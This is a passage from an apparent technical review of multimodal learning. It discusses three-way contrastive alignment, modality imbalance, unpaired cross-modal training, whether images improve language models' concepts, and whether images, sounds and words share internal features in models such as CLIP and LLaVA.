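Half the dog pictures have the caption "match" and half have "mismatch", and the same is true of the wolf pictures, the barks and the howls. Dogs also appear equally often with barks and howls. No single modality helps predict another, so there is nothing to learn from pairwise training, yet the picture and the sound together determine the caption. This pattern is called exclusive or (XOR).

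A three-way product solves the problem. Let dog, bark and "match" be +1, and wolf, howl and "mismatch" be −1. The product of the three numbers is +1 in every row of the table, and changing any caption to the wrong one makes it −1. A method called Symile uses the same idea, multiplying three vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. ConFu instead combines two modalities in a small network and aligns the output with the third. Its loss is

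$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{pair}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{fused}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the three-way part. In an XOR test by Koutoupis and colleagues, Symile and ConFu both solved the task, while pairwise training stayed at chance, about 3%. Two methods based on the area or volume that the three vectors span stayed below 15%. *HRIL*, *HRIL* (2026)'s method, takes another route and adds a three-way term to CoMM.

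Real data are harder to learn from because most examples don't need all three modalities. *Learning What Pairs Miss for Higher-Order Multimodal Alignment* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a model chooses a picture based on a caption and speech. In one example, the caption contains the French word for apple and the German word for fish. If the speech is in French, the right picture is an apple. A model that uses only pairs of modalities can narrow the choice to the apple and the fish but then has to guess, which gives 50% accuracy. The best earlier method scored 94.4% when every training example required all three modalities. When only one in ten did, its accuracy on those examples fell to 68.4%.

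Zhang and colleagues trace the fall to the wrong answers used in training. Contrastive training usually draws these at random from other examples, so one might be a picture of a teapot, which the caption alone rules out. If the pairwise part of the model scores the right picture, an apple, 5 points above the teapot and the temperature is 1, the teapot's share of the softmax is $e^{-5}/(1+e^{-5})$, or about 0.7%. That share determines how strongly the example trains the three-way part. A picture of a fish that the pairwise part scores as high as the apple would have a share of 50% and train the three-way part about 75 times as strongly.

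Their method, CHORD, therefore chooses wrong answers that fit every pair, which Zhang and colleagues call decoys. It trains a pairwise model, $q$, and draws decoys in proportion to how plausible $q$ currently finds them. Over the same training run, a separate three-way score, $r$, learns to tell the decoys from the right answer. For a target $x_3$ and the two other inputs, the best possible score is

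$$r^*(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\log\frac{p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)}{q(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)}+c(x_1,x_2),$$

where $p$ is the true distribution and $c$ does not depend on the target. If pairs already explain the data, $r^*$ is the same for every target and has no effect on the choice. CHORD raised accuracy on the examples that need all three modalities from 68.4% to 89.6%.

The three-way score helped much less on ordinary datasets. The largest gain was 3.2 points, in matching the words, voice and video of clips from MUStARD, a sarcasm-detection dataset. The gain was 1.5 points for humour, 1.3 for the 60 bird species, and half a point or less on most other datasets. Sarcasm probably gained most because a sarcastic speaker's tone often contradicts the words, so neither is enough alone. Three-way training may matter for a concept such as sarcasm, but it adds less to a concept such as "wolf", which each modality can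 indicate by itself.

### When one modality dominates

A second modality can also make a model worse. On the 100 bird species, Zhang and colleagues found that images alone identified 20.5% of the birds and sound alone about 4%. Adding sound to images lowered accuracy to 19.2% with pairwise training, 18.3% with ConFu and 13.1% with Symile. Much of the pairwise loss came from giving both inputs equal weight. When they fitted the weights to the data, pairwise accuracy rose to 20.6%, and their three-way score added only another 0.3 points.

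Unequal learning speeds cause a different kind of failure. *SiMO* (2026) reports that an object detector trained jointly on camera images and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, did worse than one trained on LiDAR alone. LiDAR gives three-dimensional positions directly, while a network must infer them from camera images. The LiDAR branch therefore learns faster, and the camera branch stays poorly trained.

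This can happen in a simple classifier that adds a score from the image to a score from the sound and converts the total into a probability that the animal is a wolf. For a photograph of a wolf, the error signal sent back to both encoders is proportional to one minus that probability. The probability starts at 0.5. Once the image score has raised it to 0.99, the error signal reaching the audio encoder is a fiftieth of its initial size.

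This limits how far sound can correct a visual shortcut. In the husky experiment, snow identified every wolf in the training photographs. If that classifier had also received howls and barks, it might have learned the snow first, and learning the sounds would then have reduced its error very little. XDC avoids this problem because its two encoders have separate objectives, so neither can reduce the other's error. The XDC paper suggests that different learning speeds may also explain why the multi-head version did worse.

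*MOSAIC* (2026) lists remedies such as slowing the stronger modality's learning, restarting the weaker encoder and withholding one modality at random during training. But *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) cites theoretical work in which an early phase of learning from one modality leaves a lasting bias that adjusting the learning speeds cannot fully correct. Training each modality separately removes the competition, but the model then cannot learn interactions such as XOR, as *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (2026) points out.

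*Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* (2026) points out that a classifier processing the same heart recording in two ways can be accurate even if one of its branches contributes almost nothing. The same could happen with sight and sound, so a claim that both shaped a concept requires a test of each one's contribution, not only of their combined accuracy.

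Adding modalities can lower accuracy, depending on the training method. When Zhang and colleagues went from three to five modalities on a robotics dataset with vision and touch, accuracy fell from 44.6% to 36.9% with Symile but rose from 41.2% to 43.8% with pairwise training and from 46.9% to 48.6% with CHORD.

### Learning across modalities without pairs

All these methods need pictures paired with matching sounds or text. A classifier can also use examples from another modality without such pairs. For instance, in CLIP's shared space, the vector for the words "Russian Blue" can serve as an extra training example for photographs of that cat breed. Lin and colleagues (2023) shared classifier weights across modalities in spaces that, like CLIP's, were already aligned. *Better Together* (Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to separately trained encoders.

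The method alternates between batches of images and batches of text and passes both through shared layers. With labelled data, a photograph of a Russian Blue and a sentence about the breed both train the classifier's weights for that class. Nobody has matched the sentence to the photograph, but the class label still links them. In a version without labels, the shared layers feed separate outputs that predict or reconstruct each modality.

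Gupta and colleagues explain the benefit of a second modality with a linear model in which images and text both measure the same hidden quantities. Information from independent measurements adds up, so if photographs supply 1 unit of information about a quantity and texts supply 4, adding the texts reduces the variance of the best estimate from 1 to 1/5. If photographs contain no information about a quantity, more photographs will never help, but texts can. The proof assumes that the learner already knows how each measurement depends on the hidden quantities. Real learners have to work this out, and they normally need image-text pairs or labels to do so.

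Without labels, the method still improved image features on all eight datasets tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. With labels, the gains were largest when there were few examples. Across ten image datasets with one labelled photograph per class, average accuracy rose from 44.6% to 47.6%. It reached 50.5% when Gupta and colleagues also set each class's initial weights to the average vector of its text.

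One study tested whether any extra data would help by training a scene classifier with text about cars. The results were about the same as with no text. For the comparison with relevant text, however, the study used the version with text-based initial weights, which makes the benefit look larger.

| Labelled photographs per class | Images only | Text about cars | Text about scenes | Text about scenes, with text-based initial weights |
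|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.2% | 35.3% | 37.3% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 57.5% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| 16 | 67.4% | 67.3% | 68.5% | 69.2% |

Even without the special initial weights, text about scenes did better than text about cars by one to three points. The content of the text therefore matters, but less than the original comparison suggests.

Gupta and colleagues also measured the boundaries directly. For an image $x$ of class $y$, they took the strongest competing class $j$ and calculated the margin,

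$$\gamma=\frac{w_y^\top x-w_j^\top x}{\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert},$$

where $w_y$ and $w_j$ are the classifier's weights for the two classes. The margin is the distance from the image to the boundary, and it is negative if the image is on the wrong side. Adding text increased the margins on the scene dataset. It also improved the *silhouette score*, which compares an item's distance from its own class with its distance from the nearest other class. This is the most direct evidence here that a second modality sharpens categories. But the image encoder was frozen in these tests, so the text improved the classifier's division of the images and not the encoder's representation of them.

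Another of their experiments added a third modality. It used a benchmark from Lin and colleagues that links photographs to sounds by category, for example dog breeds to barking. The table gives results for the 19 categories with the most accurate links.

| Task and labelled examples per class | Target modality only | Plus the other sense | Plus text | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds, 1 | 28.8% | 34.6% | 35.5% | 44.5% |
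| Sounds, 2 | 39.9% | 44.1% | 52.2% | 51.5% |
| Sounds, 4 | 52.2% | 50.0% | 52.9% | 56.6% |
| Photographs, 1 | 60.3% | 64.6% | 88.8% | 90.6% |
| Photographs, 2 | 74.1% | 76.2% | 89.7% | 91.1% |
| Photographs, 4 | 78.7% | 85.0% | 92.1% | 91.7% |

Gupta and colleagues describe steady improvement with each added modality, but there are exceptions. Adding photographs lowered accuracy on sounds when there were four examples per class, and in two rows adding both modalities did slightly worse than adding text alone. The third modality helped most when the classifier had only one labelled recording per class. When the task was to classify photographs, adding text raised accuracy by 13 to 29 points, and then adding sound raised it by less than 2 more. Sound also added little to the visual categories of birds.

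## Whether sight and sound improve a language model's concepts

In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, words improved a photograph classifier much more than sound did. Photographs and recordings could also improve a model that learns mainly from words. Someone who has only read about wolves might know that they hunt in packs but have a poor idea of how they look different from huskies. But language models learn from far more text than anyone could read, and some of it describes what wolves look and sound like.

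### What text alone provides

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Ningyu Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined what a model can learn from predicting the next word. They gave LLaMA3-70B, a text-only model, dictionary-style descriptions and had it name the thing described, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 examples in the prompt, it gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. They used the model's vector for each description, rather than for the word, as its representation of the concept, because a word such as "bat" can have several meanings.

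They then assigned each concept to the category whose members were most similar to it on average. This gave the right category 90.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% for FastText's fixed word vectors. Text alone is enough to place most objects in the right broad category, although the descriptions probably helped, since a dictionary definition of a badger usually mentions that it is a mammal.

The model did less well at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. It matched their choice 52.4% of the time. Guessing would score 33.3%, and because people disagree with one another, no model could be expected to score above about 67.7%. The model did worst when people had relied on colour or texture. Those people were looking at photographs, so some of their choices may reflect the picture rather than the concept. But Ningyu Xu and colleagues point out that people blind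 from birth also differ markedly from sighted people in what they know about colour, which suggests that language conveys colour poorly.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness, using ratings of about 4,442 words. Volunteers had rated how pleasant each word's meaning is, how easily they could picture it, and how much they experience it through each sense or through actions of each part of the body. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, which learned from text, and GPT-4, which also learned from images. The table shows the correlations between each model's ratings and the volunteers' ratings, as reported in the researchers' 2023 preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*

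| What the ratings measured | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 7 measures of emotion, salience and ease of picturing | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of 11 sensory and motor measures | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Ease of picturing | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through actions of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 improved most on the measures most closely related to sight in human ratings. Across the 18 measures, the correlation between improvement and closeness to sight was 0.77, and the pattern weakened when the researchers used a non-visual measure as the reference. They take this as a sign that learning from images made GPT-4's concepts more human-like.

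But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many undisclosed ways, and some of its gains are hard to attribute to images. Its taste ratings matched individual people's ratings as closely as those people's ratings matched one another, which was not true of GPT-3.5, yet taste ratings have little to do with sight ratings. GPT-3.5 also did unusually badly on sight and ease of picturing, which left more room for improvement there. The researchers acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of images, and in the abstract of the published version they say only that more modalities "can potentially enhance" the match with people.

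A model that gives good ratings also doesn't necessarily use the same knowledge when nobody asks for it. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 language models list properties of abstract concepts, as people had done in earlier psychology experiments. The models' lists consistently differed from people's in how they connected the concepts to experience, even though the study found internal features for sensory, emotional and social experience in two of the models.

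### Similarity judgements from 77 models

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared how people and models arrange a whole set of concepts, whereas ratings test one property at a time. They asked each of 77 open models 35,000 questions about which of two things was more similar to a third, using 128 ordinary objects such as a lion, a banjo and a car. From each model's answers, they built a 30-dimensional map that places objects the model judged similar close together. They compared this map with one based on 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people.

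To compare two maps, they rotated, rescaled and shifted the model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then calculated

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{squared distances remaining between the maps}}{\text{total squared spread of the human map}} .$$

A score of 1 would mean that the model arranges the objects exactly as people do.

Models trained on images and text scored about the same as text-only models ($t=0.34$, where a value of about 2 would be significant). When Studdiford and colleagues used a regression to account for factors such as size, context length and further training, image training predicted a lower score (coefficient −0.102). This may be because the multimodal models tended to have other features associated with higher scores, such as long contexts, so their scores, though about average, were lower than those features predicted.

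Studdiford and colleagues suggest that current multimodal training may make models less human-like, but the evidence for harm is weak. The coefficient's standard error is 0.052, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.20 to almost exactly zero. The researchers caution that they tested few multimodal models and that their evidence is only correlational. They also repeated the analysis with emotion words, and they report instruction tuning, but not image training, among the effects that held for both sets of words.

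Instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, was the strongest predictor of a human-like map, with a coefficient of 0.13. It also sharpened categories, moving objects of the same kind closer together and objects of different kinds further apart. But the maps came from answers to questions, so they reflect a model's ability to follow instructions as well as its concepts. Suppose a model's representations always place a husky closer to a wolf than to a beagle, but the model answers at random 40% of the time. It will choose the wolf only 80% of the time, so the map will understate the difference in its representations.

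The effect of further training also varied between models. For four models that researchers could examine at successive stages, the average score rose from 0.27 before instruction tuning to 0.33 after its first stage and 0.37 after its second. But Llama 3.1 8B scored lower after both stages than before, and exceeded its starting score only after a later stage of reinforcement learning.

More capable models did not always have more human-like maps. Several open models scored higher than GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 did much better on a standard test of reasoning, and FastText did notably well for such a simple method. The measure also mostly reflects broad categories, because three objects chosen at random are more likely to be unrelated, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, than to be three similar animals. Image training could therefore help a model distinguish wolves from huskies without changing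 its score much.

### The same models before and after vision training

Developers often make a multimodal model by training an existing language model further on images and text. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) used this practice for a better-controlled comparison between each of seven language models and a multimodal model built from it.

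The test used only text. A model read a description of a scene, such as one with a dog on a surfboard, and answered a question about a broader category, such as whether the scene contained any mammals. Each question had four variants that replaced the category with a wrong one, such as fruit. A model got credit only if it answered all five questions correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 3% of the time.

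The vision-trained model did better in six of the seven pairs. Most of these models did little better than chance when given the questions without the descriptions, so they had not simply memorised the answers. But vision training often includes practice at answering questions about scenes, which could also help with written scenes.

Qin and colleagues tested whether vision training had changed the models' knowledge of categories. When they asked the models directly whether, for example, a cat is a feline, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. They also used representational similarity analysis to compare how the models arranged their vectors for words. The correlation between the two models in a pair was at least 0.95, and neither was consistently closer to the arrangement in WordNet, a large hand-built dictionary of categories. Vision training also did not move the vectors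 for a category and its members closer together in any pair.

The clearest differences appeared when a model used its knowledge in context. For the pair of models with the most obvious improvement, the researchers reduced the vectors for whole questions to two dimensions and drew a line between questions that named a correct category and questions that named a wrong one. The line separated the two groups better in the vision-trained model. This sharper boundary is between two kinds of question about dogs, so it doesn't show that the model separates dogs from wolves more sharply.

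Vision training might help because members of some categories look alike. Horses resemble other equines, whereas fish and mammals, though both vertebrates, look little alike. The vision-trained model was more accurate when a thing looked like other members of its category (a slope of 0.52, with a standard error of 0.19). For the original language model, the slope was 0.23, with a standard error of 0.17. Qin and colleagues conclude that visual similarity matters specifically for the vision-trained model. However, the gap between the slopes is 0.29, only slightly larger than its own standard error of about 0.25 (if the estimates are independent), so the explanation is plausible but needs a stronger test.

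### Learning words from little text

LLaMA3-70B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A child hears at most about 60 million words in the first five years. Pictures might be more useful to a learner that gets so little language, because it has fewer chances to work out a word's meaning from other words.

Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, tested whether images help language models learn word meanings. They trained small models on between 4,300 and 2.1 million captioned images, with about 50 million tokens of text in the largest set. Some models learned from the captions alone, and others also received image features from a frozen vision encoder that had never learned from text. In one version, the researchers split each caption into words and used each word as a separate label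 for the image.

With little data, the models that learned from images and single words did better than text-only models on two tests. Their word vectors agreed more closely with human judgements of which words are related, and linear probes could more easily predict properties from these vectors, such as whether a thing is edible. By 50 million tokens, the text-only models did as well or better. On two other tests, which covered parts of speech and relations such as synonyms and opposites, the models that learned from single words did worse.

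The benefit was greater for concrete words than for abstract ones. Models that learned from images and single words did worse than text-only models at relating verbs, probably because still images contain little information about actions. They also differed more from people in how they related colour words. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that people group "red" and "green" together because both are colours, whereas the models gave too much weight to how different they look.

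### Why the gains fade

A picture helps most when text has provided few clues to a word's meaning. As a rough illustration, suppose each sentence containing the word "wolf" supplies one unit of information about some property of wolves, and all the available pictures together supply ten. As in Gupta and colleagues' model of independent sources, the variance of the best estimate is one divided by the total. After ten sentences, adding the pictures halves the variance, from 1/10 to 1/20. After 1,000 sentences, it cuts the variance by about 1%, from 1/1,000 to 1/1,010. In the experiments, the number of pictures also grew with the amount of text, but the hundredth picture of a wolf probably adds less new information than the tenth.

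This explanation applies only to properties that people write about. If writers rarely mention what shade of grey a wolf is, more text will be a poor substitute for a photograph. That would explain why LLaMA3-70B still had trouble with colour and texture, while text-only models soon caught up on tests of which words are related.

The training objective also limits what a model learns from pictures. In the caption "a wolf howling at the moon", the words before "moon" already make it likely, so using the photograph would hardly reduce the prediction error. Zhuang and colleagues tested GIT, a model that receives image features before the caption and is trained to predict each word. When trained on full captions, it related words to one another in almost the same way as a text-only model.

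Contrastive training had a different problem. It did much worse with full captions than with single words, even though full captions contain more information. The objective compares a whole caption with a whole image, so it does little to show which word goes with which part of the image. When the caption is only the word "wolf", the model has fewer possible matches to consider.

Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2024), in *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling*, designed a method that avoids both problems. It trains a model to predict the next word and also to match individual words with images, using the combined loss

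$$L=L_{\text{text}}+0.3\,L_{\text{match}} .$$

The matching takes place in the model's first layer, where each token can draw only on the two before it. Images therefore affect how the model represents individual words before it combines them into a sentence. Results were generally worse when the researchers moved the matching to the third layer or matched whole sentences instead.

With this method, the advantage in relating words and predicting their properties lasted up to 50 million tokens, the largest amount tested. The models also got better at predicting text without pictures. Their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, fell by about 5%. The gain was largest for concrete words, but there was again none for verbs.

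The training methods therefore caused part of the earlier decline. This doesn't show that the advantage would persist in a large language model, because LLaMA3-70B was trained on about 300,000 times as much text as the largest models in this experiment.

### The BabyLM competition

BabyLM is a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words. Its 2024 edition added a multimodal track, in which entrants could use as many images as they liked. Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that three teams submitted eight models and none beat the organisers' baselines. By 2026, the organisers had merged the track into the text tracks because its entries had still not outperformed the baselines (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

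The competition is poor evidence about what images contribute. On tests of language, the best multimodal baseline averaged about half a point higher than the best text-only baseline. The winning text-only entry averaged about ten points higher than either, but it used a different architecture and training objective. Captions made up half of the 100 million words in the organisers' multimodal dataset, so a model trained on it had images but less ordinary language to learn from.

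Mueller and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to solve tasks from one modality alone, combined the modalities badly, or gained an early advantage that disappeared with more training. Many of the tests also covered grammar, which we shouldn't expect pictures to teach. Every entry did poorly on the world knowledge test, where the best score was 58.4% and guessing would give 50%.

Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, tried to add visual information without giving up any training text. The title refers to St Augustine's account of learning to speak, in which adults name things and point to them. A language model's word vectors usually start as random numbers, but Bylinina started many of them at the average features of image regions labelled with the word. The vector for "banana", for example, started as an average over pictures of bananas. The features came from encoders trained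 only on images. The model then trained on about 10 million words of text and no more pictures.

Across nine versions of the model, grammar scores showed no consistent improvement, but scores on a test of objects' properties rose every time, by an average of 1.3 percentage points. Bylinina then tested visual properties, for example by checking whether a model gave "A cucumber is green" a higher probability than "A dune is green". In three repeated runs, the models that started from pictures scored 2.2 to 2.9 points higher, with the largest improvement on colour. Together with Zhuang and colleagues' results, this suggests that pictures help a model learn what colour things are more than how colours relate to one another.

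By the end of training on text, the vectors had moved far from their starting points, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.15 between the initial and final vectors. But they kept some of their original arrangement. The similarities among the words still had a correlation of 0.31 with those among the original image features, compared with 0.10 in a model that started from random numbers.

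However, the improvement may not come from the pictured words themselves, which were also the most common in the text. After Bylinina adjusted for frequency, pairs of nouns whose vectors had started from pictures improved by 1.2 points and other pairs by 1.0. She then generated pictures for 1,155 more words. These words did not improve, as they should have if the pictures were responsible, but the test was inconclusive because the generated scenes often contained several target objects and gave many words nearly identical vectors. Starting from pictures may help the model as a whole instead of giving it better concepts of particular objects.

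The pictures in these experiments came with captions or labels written by people. Everyday speech is less helpful, since a parent may mention a dog after it has left the room. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) tested a contrastive model trained on BabyView, a collection of video filmed from a child's point of view. On a two-choice noun test, the model scored 52.0%, barely above chance, while CLIP scored 94.6%. CLIP also learned from far more data, so loosely matched speech may account for only part of the gap. Zhuang and colleagues describe a more encouraging study by Vong and colleagues, in which a similar model trained on one child's video matched words to objects well within that child's experience but generalised only modestly to other pictures.

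### What is known about sound

Researchers know much less about what sound adds to a language model's concepts. The comparisons by Studdiford, Qin, Zhuang, Bylinina and their colleagues all add images to text, not recordings. The word ratings give some reason to think sound could help. Qihui Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with individual people about experience through sight, touch and taste as closely as those people agreed with one another, but not about hearing or smell. But GPT-4 did well on touch and taste without direct experience of either, so a lack of recordings may not be the cause of its weakness with hearing. More text may not remove that weakness, since stronger language models did no better in Koepke and colleagues' test with short audio captions.

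One BabyLM entry that Mueller and colleagues describe converted the training text into phonetic symbols to give language models information about pronunciation. The models got better at tasks such as recognising plausible invented words, but worse on the standard language tests. The symbols show how to pronounce "howl" but contain no information about the sound a wolf makes. A more direct test would repeat Qin and colleagues' comparison by asking language models, in writing, which animals sound alike before and after training on recordings. Recordings might also help with verbs such as "bark" and "howl", about which still photographs provide little information.

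## Whether images, sounds and words share internal features

Qin and colleagues found that training on images barely changed how language models arrange their vectors for words, but that finding doesn't show how the models represent the images. A model could represent wolf photographs, howls and the word "wolf" in much the same way, or it could keep a separate concept for each and translate between them when needed. Both kinds of model could give the same answers, so researchers examine the representations directly.

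### Neurons for pictures and printed words

In 2021, Goh and colleagues reported that single neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond to the same thing in several forms. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the printed word "spider". This neuron might not represent an abstract concept, because the encoder received the word as a picture. It might only have learned which letters tend to appear in pictures of spiders.

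Karki and colleagues tested whether CLIP's encoder relies on a word's general look by pairing 90 object names with unrelated words one letter away, such as "horse" and "house". In the early and middle layers, a photograph of a horse was about as similar to the printed word "house" as to "horse". It became more similar to "horse" only in the deepest layers. The billion-parameter DINO and MAE encoders, which were trained without captions, showed no such difference at any depth. However, a DINO model with 7 billion parameters and more training data developed some transfer between photographs and printed words. Captions may therefore not be necessary for this transfer, perhaps because web pictures often show a thing next to its printed name.

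### The semantic hub hypothesis

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that a language model trained on several kinds of data brings inputs with the same meaning close together in its middle layers. These models represent each word, image patch or stretch of sound as a vector called a *hidden state*, which every layer updates. The hypothesis is named after the hub-and-spoke theory of the brain.

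In their first test, they measured the cosine similarity between an image's hidden state and its caption's at each layer, then subtracted the average similarity for mismatched images and captions. The difference was positive for 1,000 captioned images in two vision-language models, LLaVA and Chameleon. It was also positive in the intermediate layers of SALMONN, an audio-language model, for 1,000 sounds with labels such as "duck quacking". The vision-language models' training never directly rewarded this similarity. But a wolf photograph passes the test if it is closer to "a wolf" than to an average caption, which might be about a kitchen, so the test gives little information about whether the similarity is specific enough to distinguish a wolf from a dog.

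The second test uses the *logit lens*. A language model predicts its next word by comparing its final hidden state with a vector for every word or word part in its vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison with hidden states from earlier layers. When LLaVA processed plain red, green, blue or black images, the colour's English name was the nearest vocabulary item for just over 20% of image patches in some middle layers, far above chance.

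The models also seem to organise this shared space around the main language of their training data. When Llama-3, which was trained mostly on English, processes Chinese text, the representations in its later middle layers are closer to the English word for what comes next than to the Chinese one. A model trained mostly on Chinese shows the reverse pattern. This gives some support to the view that language supplies the categories. However, developers commonly build multimodal models on top of text models, so pictures may end up near words because the model learned the words first.

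Wu and colleagues then tested whether changing the hidden states would change the model's answers. They gave Chameleon pictures containing two colours and asked it to name both. At the positions of one colour, they replaced the hidden states with the vector for a new colour word minus the vector for the old one. They counted a trial as a success only if the model named both the new colour and the untouched one, because a vector that merely made the model say "green" would probably disrupt both answers. At the best layer, more than 80% of trials succeeded.

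For sound, they asked SALMONN whether the animal in each of 1,000 recordings was a mammal. For a wolf's howl, for example, they could add the vector for "owl" and subtract the one for "wolf", which made the model more likely to answer "no". For animals that are not mammals, adding a mammal's vector and subtracting the original animal's made "yes" more likely. This is the best evidence in the paper that the models use a shared space, because the inserted word is not itself the answer, so the model had to use information about owls to reach it.

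These interventions show that later layers can use a word's vector in place of a picture or a sound, but not that pictures and sounds normally produce such a vector. The later layers may be able to process different vectors for words, pictures and sounds, much as someone who reads both French and English can understand an English word in a French sentence.

### Counting shared features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that breaks a model's vectors into simpler parts. It approximates each vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary,

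$$x\approx\sum_i z_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is a direction and most of the activations $z_i$ are zero. Researchers call each direction a *feature* and interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate it. For example, one feature might be active for pictures of surfboards.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on image and caption vectors from CLIP and three other models. They gave each feature a modality score,

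$$M_i=\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb E_{\text{image}}[z_i]+\mathbb E_{\text{text}}[z_i]}.$$

A feature with an average activation of 0.3 on images and 0.1 on text scores 0.75. Most features scored close to 0 or 1, and nearly all the total activation belonged to features that respond to only one modality. This result held across training runs. In one of the models, 512 of the 4,096 features held about 99% of the activation. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder from different starting points, these 512 features were very similar each time (0.92 out of 1), although the full dictionaries were not (0.16).

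These results appear to contradict the hub hypothesis, at least for these models, but an autoencoder can make a shared feature look specific to one modality by keeping only the strongest activations. Suppose that wolf photographs score 0.5 along some direction, wolf captions score 0.3 and everything else scores 0.1. If the autoencoder discards scores below 0.4, the feature responds only to photographs and has a modality score of 1, even though its direction distinguishes wolves from everything else in both modalities. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many such single-modality features whose directions were almost useless for telling images from text, but the most active features usually did separate the two.

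They also looked for pairs of features that link images and captions. Their *bridge score* is high when one feature is active for an image, another is active for the matching caption, and the two point in similar directions. For example, a visual feature for surfboards had links to a cluster of related caption features.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that the same concept has different directions in images and text. They trained one autoencoder on images and another on text. For each of 65 kinds of object, they then found the feature in each autoencoder that best indicated it. The average cosine distance between the two features was 0.511, where 0 would mean the same direction. Training two autoencoders separately adds some noise, but features from different modalities were further apart than features from separate autoencoders trained on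 the same modality.

A distance of 0.511 is a cosine similarity of about 0.49, or an angle of roughly 60 degrees. A single direction halfway between the two features would capture only $(1+0.49)/2$, or about 74%, of each feature's squared length. Two separate directions would capture all of it, so an autoencoder trained for accurate reconstruction will use two if it has enough capacity. A wolf feature found in photographs would still pick up about half the strength of the corresponding feature in captions, so the two concepts are related but not identical.

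Different directions could still form the same arrangement, just as turning a map doesn't change the distances on it. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* to rebuild image vectors from word vectors. They learn one rotation for all the word vectors, which leaves the angles between them unchanged. The rebuilt vectors keep most of the original model's performance. Their training doesn't require an exact match to the original image vectors, so one rotation may explain only part of the difference between modalities.

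The number of shared features also depends on the kind of autoencoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes one that reconstructs a vector in steps. The early steps account for content specific to images or text, and later steps find features common to both, such as one for "zebra". Standard autoencoders trained on the same vectors learn separate features for images and text.

Some models that generate text also show evidence of shared features. *Line of Sight* (2025) cites a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude that responds to both text and images. Researchers found it with an autoencoder trained only on text, so training the autoencoder on images can't have created the link. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the features in LLaVA that were most active for images of a class with those most active for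 text about it, and found overlap for most of the classes examined.

A feature that is active in two modalities doesn't necessarily mean the same thing in both. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 42.6% of features at the model's input responded to both text and speech, compared with 2.6% at the last layer. The model has hardly processed anything at the input, so the overlap there is unlikely to reflect shared meaning.

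Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, test more directly whether a feature means the same thing in images and text. One AI model describes the image regions that activate a feature. A second separately summarises those descriptions and the text that activates the feature, then judges whether the two summaries agree. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another vision-language model, features were much less coherent for images than for text, with scores of 0.49 and 0.87 at one middle layer. Encouraging each feature to cover a whole object instead of scattered patches gave more features consistent meanings, so some of the apparent mismatch comes from the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that features with the same label can still have different effects on a model's output.

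### The modality gap

CLIP learns to match images with captions, yet a modality gap still separates the two in its shared space. The simplest measure of the gap is the difference between the average image vector and the average text vector,

$$g=\mu_{\text{image}}-\mu_{\text{text}} .$$

*One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) examined this difference in CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP. Across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the difference's squared length. A vector's position along that direction was enough to tell images from text perfectly.

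A made-up example shows how a model can match images with captions despite the gap. Suppose every vector has length 1. Half of its squared length comes from a modality coordinate, which is positive for images and negative for text, and the other half encodes meaning. A photograph of a wolf then has the following similarities.

| Compared with the wolf photograph | From meaning | From modality | Total |
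|---|---|---|---|
| Caption "a wolf" | 0.45 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Caption "a dog" | 0.30 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Photograph of a teapot | 0.05 | +0.50 | 0.55 |

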